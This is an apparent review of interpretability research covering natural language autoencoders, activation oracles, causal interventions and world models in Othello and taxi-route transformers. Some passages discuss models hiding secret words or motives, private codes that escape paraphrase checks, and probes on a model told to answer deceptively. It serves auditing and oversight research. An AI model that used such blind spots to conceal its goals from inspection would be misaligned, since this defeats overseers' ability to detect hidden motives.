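NLA descriptions contain many invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA's accuracy was 64% for claims about themes, 28% for named people, places and things, and 24% for finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

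Suppose an activation has only two possible states, one for Paris and one for Rome. If the verbaliser always writes "Rome" for Paris and "Paris" for Rome, a reconstructor trained alongside it will learn to swap them back and will rebuild every activation perfectly from false descriptions. Training also does little to remove false details that don't affect the reconstruction.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* comes close to the first situation in practice. The paper compares two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained in the normal way and one that started from deliberately false guesses about the text. They ended with almost the same explained variance, 0.70 and 0.68. After joint training, only 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims were plausible given the text, down from 21% before, and 0.7% of the other NLA's claims were.

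These descriptions did contain some true information. Even when Claude was told to write falsehoods, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the last word matters a lot for rebuilding the activation. An NLA that started from guesses about only the end of the text had an explained variance of 0.67. Training removed material that didn't help the reconstructor. When the researchers added "Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess, the phrase disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps.

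*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed specific claims in descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B activations one at a time and rebuilt the activation from each edited description. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims, though the true share is probably higher because the method often missed information that the activations did contain. Paraphrasing whole descriptions did little harm, but hiding their content words ruined the reconstruction, which suggests that it depends mostly on the general subject. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general subject, so the verbaliser may be adding details that the activations lack.

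In artificial data where the correct description was known, Dingeto found private codes like the swapped cities. In every standard training run, the reconstruction depended on false wording. A second reconstructor that had never seen the verbaliser's output was mostly unaffected by this wording but still relied on true claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and found only small losses. That is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order, but these tests wouldn't detect the swapped cities, because "Rome" still means Rome in French.

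Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased as training improved reconstruction. In descriptions from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76–93% of claims had no support in the text. A language model that read only the descriptions could still answer classification questions about the text with 79–86% accuracy.

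A claim that the text doesn't support can still be true of the activation. For example, a description might say that the next sentence will mention a price, and the activation may encode that prediction even though nothing in the text so far supports it. The figures are therefore better evidence of how reliably NLAs describe the input than of how reliably they describe the model's processing. But if an NLA often gets checkable claims wrong, there is little reason to trust its claims that can't be checked.

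Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues show that if all vectors have length 1, the smallest possible average error for a description is

2 − 2·‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that could lead to that description. Suppose the possible activations are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally likely. The description "horizontal" rules out half of them, but the average is still zero, so the error stays at 2. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions for narrowing down the possibilities even when the average stays the same. It kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth of unsupported claims.

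Bazzani and Mossing instead rewarded true claims and penalized false ones during a short final stage of training. This made descriptions considerably more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague. The reward covers only claims that a judge can verify from the text, so it may do little for claims about hidden reasoning. All their evaluation scores improved over the first 100 training steps, but with more training some fell while reconstruction kept improving.

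### Activation oracles

An NLA's description may not mention the property a researcher cares about. The researcher can instead ask about that property using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" Like an NLA, it produces text, but it is trained on examples with known answers. Researchers can then ask about a new concept without labeling data for it.

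Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and added an activation v to the oracle's own vector h at each one:

h′ = h + ‖h‖·v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples, which included questions about a model's instructions, yes/no classification, and predicting the text before or after an activation. They then tested the oracles on models that withhold information. In one test, based on the game Taboo, a model gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. They warn that oracles often guess wrongly and give an answer even when their confidence is low.

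An oracle can also give a correct answer that reveals nothing about the other model. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier method of this type on questions such as which currency a country uses. With activations from Llama 3.1, the method was right 64% of the time. The same language model did equally well given only the original text. When the reader could supply facts that the target model could not, it often gave its own answer. The Taboo test is better in this respect because the secret word isn't in the text.

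In July 2026, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reported that an oracle can do worse if it trains on activations from the model it will inspect. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. When the copies had trained only on Taboo and gave helpful hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret only 35%.

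The loss was mostly specific to one word. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Each oracle probably learned to ignore its model's secret word because the word left a trace in all the activations during training but was never the answer to a question.

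The information was still inside the oracle, since a linear probe on one of its late layers identified the secret word far more often than chance. The probe might only have detected which copy the activations came from, but this is less of a concern because removing the changes that training had made to the oracle's layers 18 to 23 partly restored the probability of the right word. Those changes were therefore blocking information that the oracle could otherwise have used.

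The experiment covers one base model and five words, and the effect was smaller for models that refused to give hints. Verbal methods can still find such secrets in some cases. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave an NLA the difference between a Taboo model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the secret word for most models. When an oracle fails to mention a concept, the cause may be its training.

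### Checking a verbal reading

The easiest check is to give a capable language model the same text, without the activations, and ask it the same question. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to explanations of behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the output range of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were called "max" and "min", but only once when they were called "a" and "b". The researchers asked AI agents to predict whether edits like this renaming would change a model's behaviour. Agents that could also consult an SAE, an NLA or an oracle did no better than agents that saw only the conversation.

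The outputs of these tools usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. An NLA did so for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. So if one description mentions a user's nationality and a later one mentions a change of language, that is a reason to run an experiment, much as a correlation between two measurements would be.

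Repetition helps separate stable readings from invented ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recur in descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, and that broad themes are more reliable than details. They also found that rewording a question to an oracle could change scores by about 10%, so it helps to ask in several ways. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) recommends having the oracle score each possible answer directly if the researcher can list them. Otherwise, agreement among twenty sampled answers gave the best estimate of confidence. However, agreement can't expose a blind spot or a private code, because those errors are consistent too.

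One can test a specific claim in an NLA description by changing only that claim and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes, preferably with a reconstructor that didn't train with the verbaliser. If the reconstruction doesn't get worse, it gives no support for the claim. If it does, a probe trained on labelled examples can test whether the activation contains the stated property. Dingeto improved such probes by training a small language model to keep chosen content linearly readable. The probes then ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without this training. But someone has to choose the content in advance, and not having to do so is the main advantage of a reading made without labels.

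When a reading method doesn't report a concept, a researcher should test the method on activations known to contain that concept, from the same layer and the same kind of text, before drawing any conclusion. In the audit of the model with a secret motive, an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced terms for that motive, while NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model did not. A researcher who had used only the later layer could have wrongly concluded that the model had no secret motive.

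## Testing whether the network uses what was read

To test whether a network uses information read from its activations, researchers change the activations and measure the effect on the output. For example, when researchers changed the activations that represent the number of characters in a line, the model broke the line in a different place. Such experiments are the best evidence of use, but they can make unused information look important or fail to detect real use.

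### Removing, replacing and adding

The simplest intervention is ablation. For an activation vector h and a direction d of length 1, it removes everything along d:

h′ = h − (d·h)·d

This sets the reading along d to zero, which may be an abnormal value. If the readings normally lie between 8 and 12, a reading of zero may disrupt the network whatever the direction stands for. A gentler version gives every input the average reading m, so that the direction no longer distinguishes one input from another:

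h′ = h + (m − d·h)·d

Patching takes the new value from a second input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of running a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saving the activations of one component, and inserting them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component carries information that matters for the answer. Patching along a single direction replaces only the reading on that direction:

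h′ = h + (d·h_source − d·h)·d

Steering needs no second input. It adds a vector v with a strength α that the researcher chooses:

h′ = h + α·v

If ablation ruins a behaviour, the behaviour depended on something in the removed part. If patching in activations from a second input changes the output to match the one that input produces, the patched part can carry the difference between the two inputs. Successful steering shows only that changing the activations can control the output, and a large change may take them far outside their normal range.

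Removing a direction and moving activations along it can lead to different conclusions about whether a network uses that direction. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked language models about imaginary worlds, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. In all eight models, a linear probe recovered the answer implied by the prompt at least 96.9% of the time, but the models gave that answer only 35–53% of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found a direction that separated pairs of ordinary questions with opposite answers. Removing it eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two questions in a pair. Yet moving the activation along this direction changed the model's accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

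Replacing the whole vector at layer 27 with one from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. But Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers, so this patch may have done little more than copy the other question's answer. Removing the direction gave better evidence that it matters, though that test covered only 30 pairs.

### Controls for an intervention

Any change to the activations may affect the output, so researchers compare it with a change of the same size in a random direction. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, found directions for categories such as "part of France". To move Paris to Germany, they changed its vector in every layer:

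h′ = h + β·‖h‖·(v_Germany − v_France)

The edit succeeded if the model then assigned a higher probability to "Germany" than to "France" as the continuation of "Paris is part of". In Llama-3.1-8B, such edits succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for edits using random directions of the same length.

Random directions are a weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to almost everything the network uses. A direction that matters for something else is a stricter control. When Ding and Zhang removed a random direction, the difference between paired questions barely changed, but removing a direction derived from nonsense questions reduced it by 32%. The main result, a 96% reduction, is still much larger, though the random control alone would have made it look more specific than it was.

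Researchers also need to check outputs that should stay the same. If an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to China, the model should still place it in Eastern Asia and in Asia. In Llama-3.1-8B, the region and continent answers each stayed the same in 85% of location edits. A simpler method, which used average activations as directions, preserved them 87% of the time, but it changed the country only 29% of the time, compared with 42% for the first method. This check is useful only alongside a measure of the intended effect, because an edit that does nothing would also pass it.

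When the new country was on another continent, the country changed in 30% of cases and the continent in 63%. One edit that moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco also moved it to Northern Africa and Africa. This is some evidence that the directions belong to a wider hierarchy. But because the continent changed more often than the country, the results don't show that the model infers the continent from the country.

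Finally, the output has to stay valid. If a model that should answer "True" or "False" starts repeating a word instead, its output has changed, but the change isn't evidence about how the model represents truth. Researchers should report how many outputs remain valid at each intervention strength and check whether the effect holds among those outputs.

### Editing the board in Othello models

The best-known successful test of this kind uses Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and capture enclosed discs by flipping them. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time. To check that it had not memorized games, the researchers trained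 another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible openings, and its error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained a nonlinear probe to read the board from the model's activations and adjusted those activations until the probe's output changed for one square. The edited board had a different set of legal moves. If it had N legal moves, they compared those with the model's top N predictions and counted missing and illegal moves as errors. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that can't arise in legal play, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have memorized what follows such boards, so it must have applied something like the rules to the edited position.

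The edit worked best when the researchers repeated it in each layer from the middle of the network onwards. After a single edit, the next layer restored the original disc, because it could still use unedited activations from earlier moves. A researcher who edited only one layer might have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got the same effect by adding a vector. The model represents each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, so they could flip a disc by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and removing one left 0.02. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it for one such disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. These edits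 are more convincing than the original ones because adding a fixed vector leaves much less room to find an unusual change that happens to work.

Reading the board from an Othello model's activations is much easier than showing that the model uses it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even from a model with one layer. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier research suggests that OthelloGPT first updates the board and then derives the legal moves.

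That account seems incomplete. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Near the end, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board still worked at this stage, with 0.11 errors on average, so the model probably combines the board with other ways of finding legal moves.

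### Readable information with little effect

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took apart a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B. The model had instructions to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at layer 20 into features, each with an activity fᵢ and a direction dᵢ. They ranked the features in two ways:

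probe alignment = |w·dᵢ|

output sensitivity = average of |∂M/∂fᵢ|

Here w is the probe's direction and M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". Only 2 of the 16 features most aligned with the probe were among the 16 to which the output was most sensitive. This is far more than the 0.02 expected by chance, but most of the features the probe reads are not the ones that affect the answer most. The top 200 features in each list had 22 in common.

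The researchers then removed sets of features from the activations:

h′ = h − Σ fᵢ·dᵢ

Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score by 24%, but removing the shared ones shifted it by only 5%.

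The researchers chose the shared features partly for their effect on the output, which explains part of the gap. When they derived the rankings from half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The probe ranking also doesn't account for how active a feature is, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. A probe's weights alone are evidently a poor guide to which features affect the answer, since taking activity into account as well raised the share of flipped answers from 6.1% to 17.6%.

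Tiwari and colleagues started from a direction that already affected Gemma's answers and asked which of its parts produced the effect, so their results don't mean that Gemma ignores the truth direction. Removing the shared features did not make the model honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, and accuracy did not rise. The main experiment covers only one model, one layer and one kind of question.

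Hierarchical relations show a similar gap in some models. In Qwen3-14B, the directions that Sakata and colleagues found identified an organism's category 80% of the time, but edits along them succeeded only 12% of the time. In Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 90% and 65%. For research topics, edits succeeded less than 20% of the time in all four models. Directions found in one subject area often identified categories in another but usually failed to change the answers there.

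A failed edit can mean that the model doesn't use the information, but it can also mean that the researcher pushed in the wrong direction. Suppose a signal s and some noise n reach two units as

h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n

The best direction for reading a property from a network's activations can be useless for changing an output that depends on that property. For example, if a probe reads a property s perfectly as h₁ − h₂, the difference between two units' activations, its direction is (1, −1). If the network's output is h₁ + h₂, adding any multiple of (1, −1) leaves the output the same, because it raises one unit as much as it lowers the other. The output still depends on s. The difference between the average activations for s = 1 and s = 0 is (1, 0), and adding that vector raises the output by 1, which matches the average effect of changing s from 0 to 1.

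Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, avoided this problem by using a difference of means, but their edits still failed. They studied the realization effect, people's tendency to take more risks after a loss on paper than after a settled one. In Gemma 3 4B, a direction calculated from 756 pairs of prompts distinguished open from settled outcomes in new prompts. The researchers added this direction at several strengths while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk. The median change in both choices was zero at every strength.

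Steering at a strength of +100 raised the average wager by 15 francs, but steering at −50 also raised it, by 12. If the direction had controlled the wager, steering the opposite way should have lowered it. Steering also disturbed the format of some answers. At −50, 106 of the 216 answers to prompts from one source did not contain exactly two whole numbers. Restricting the analysis to answers with the right format gave much the same result.

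The direction may have had little to control. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model to classify outcomes as open or settled, it was right only 52% of the time without steering. A model that can barely make the distinction when asked plausibly doesn't rely on it when choosing a wager. But the researchers changed one layer at one token position, and in the Othello model the next layer could undo such an edit.

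### Learned directions that do too much

Researchers can also search directly for a direction that changes the output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains one or more directions so that patching along them makes the model give the answer the researcher expects. This avoids choosing a direction that can be used to decode information but has little effect on the output when changed. However, the training may find a way to change the output that the network doesn't normally use.

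Makelov and colleagues show how with a network that simply copies a number x:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third unit carries the number to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero for every input. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the third unit unchanged. The readings along this direction differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and the hidden layer becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the third unit's value. The readings differ only because the first unit varies, but the patch changes the output through the second unit, which is inactive without the patch.

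They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model read sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The correct next word is "Mary". They looked for the information about which name came first, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. Patching one whole MLP layer had an effect of −8%, meaning it slightly strengthened the preference. Patching one learned direction in the same layer removed 46.7%. When they took out the part of this direction that has no effect on the output of the next set of weights, the effect fell to 13.5%.

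In the residual stream, by contrast, patching the whole vector removed 124% of the preference, and patching only a learned direction removed 141%. Figures above 100% mean that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. Patching still removed 128% without the part of the direction that has no effect on the output of later weights. Makelov and colleagues consider this direction faithful to the model's normal computation.

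Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They add that patching the suspicious MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components normally contribute to an answer, so one that consistently shifts the preference by half is important. On average, the model favours the right name by odds of about 33 to 1. Reducing the log odds by 46.7% lowers this to about 6 to 1, a large change even when the answer stays the same.

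Wu and colleagues' other objection is that the test for an illusion also rejects the third unit in the copying network. Removing the part of that unit's direction that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this shorter vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, so the test cannot separate the two in this network.

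Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating its coordinates makes the two directions swap roles. The comparison with the whole MLP layer in GPT-2 is better evidence, because such a rotation would have to mix separate parts of the model. A learned direction in that layer can change the answer, but the layer as a whole does not normally pass on the information.

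Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend making this comparison for every learned direction, since patching the whole vector involves no training. Let Δ be the difference between the two activation vectors and w the slopes of the output with respect to the activations. If the output is roughly linear, the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole:

w·Δ = Σₖ (w·dₖ)(dₖ·Δ)

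For example, if w = (3, −2) and Δ = (1, 1), patching both units changes the output by 1. Patching only the first changes it by 3, and patching only the second changes it by −2. Patching the first unit alone has three times the effect of patching both because the second unit's contribution partly cancels the first's. The larger effect doesn't mean that the first unit represents the concept more purely.

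Tanyel and Ayvaz found an excess of the same size in Qwen2.5-0.5B. On film reviews, a direction trained to make the desired answer as likely as possible had three times the effect of the whole vector just before the output. Across fourteen models, training DAS to match the total effect of changing the input, rather than to maximize the effect, removed most of the excess at this point. Researchers should therefore not count an effect larger than the whole vector's as stronger evidence that they have located the concept.

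### Flexible mappings and backup pathways

Some researchers look for variables that do not lie along straight directions by converting the activations into new coordinates, changing one coordinate, and converting the result back. If the conversion can be any invertible function, this test gives little evidence that the network uses the variable. As long as every input produces a different activation vector, a flexible enough conversion can map each vector to whatever values a proposed algorithm would produce for that input.

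*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can match any network perfectly in this way. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights. The learned conversions also worked on new inputs, so testing on held-out data did not reveal the problem. Running the same test on an untrained network exposes it, because such a network should not implement the algorithm.

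Allowing only linear conversions removes much of this freedom but could miss variables that the network stores in another form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model using a variable with a nonlinear representation. This gives the restriction some support, although researchers who search mainly with linear methods are unlikely to find a counterexample. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends using linear conversions when there is independent reason to expect a linear representation, and otherwise weighing accuracy against the complexity of the conversion.

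Backup pathways cause the opposite error. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and others in which later components of a language model became active when the researchers removed an earlier one. This can hide the fact that the model normally uses the earlier component.

Suppose two units both hold the number 3, and the output is the larger of the two. Setting either unit to zero leaves the output at 3, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. Setting both to zero changes the output to 0. Testing one unit in both directions can also reveal that it affects the output, because lowering it to 1 has no effect but raising it to 5 changes the output to 5. When ablating one part of a network has no effect, it is worth ablating it together with other parts that hold the same information.

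### Testing a map through behaviour

A network that uses an accurate map should behave consistently in situations that the map covers. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) without changing any activations. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". The model trained on random routes almost always predicted a legal turn, and a linear probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time.

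Checking whether a model's moves are legal can be a weak test. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination should allow exactly the same continuations. The model trained on random routes scored only 0.50 out of 1 on this test. It scored much higher, 0.99 and 1.00, at distinguishing routes that led to different places.

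They also drew a map from the model's routes. It contained impossible streets, such as one labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. The researchers also forced detours by replacing the model's choice, 75% of the time, with the legal move it ranked lowest. The model then completed only 51% of routes validly. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

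The Othello model trained on random games scored well on the same tests, which agrees with the success of editing its board representation. The model trained on championship games scored poorly, although its results on simpler tests had been similar.

*World Modeling in Transformers* revises the conclusion about the taxi model. The researchers calculated a vector for each intersection and tested whether the model used it. They placed the taxi one move from its destination, subtracted the vector for its actual intersection, and added the vector for another intersection that was also one move away but required a different move. The model chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used the vectors of random intersections and none without an edit. Edits using directions from a linear probe succeeded at most 59% of the time, which also suggests that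 the best direction for reading is not always the best for editing.

The model also has a circular representation of the direction to the destination. Steering this representation made the taxi head in the chosen direction. Removing it made distant destinations much harder to reach but left the moves legal, which is a more specific effect than general damage to the model would have.

The researchers traced most illegal moves to errors in locating the taxi, not to a faulty map. On long, unusual routes, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and overlapping vectors for other intersections interfere with it. The model may then choose a move that would be legal at another intersection. In the test with two routes to the same place, the correct intersection was readable at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs examined, including 94 that failed. The errors came later, as the model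 continued along a difficult route.

Adding the vector for the correct intersection after each move raised the share of routes without illegal moves from 91.5% to 97.3% and the score for matching continuations from 0.52 to 0.69. Vafa and colleagues were therefore right that the model is unreliable, but its routes were poor evidence about what it had stored. The remaining errors suggest that strengthening the position signal does not completely fix the problem.

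Even this unusually thorough study does not show that the model uses a geometric map. A linear readout recovers the intersections' latitude and longitude almost perfectly, but the researchers did not test whether the model uses that layout. Their edits show that it uses the identity of the current intersection and the direction of the destination. It could do this with a compass and a list of the possible moves at each intersection and where they lead, without using the distances between places.
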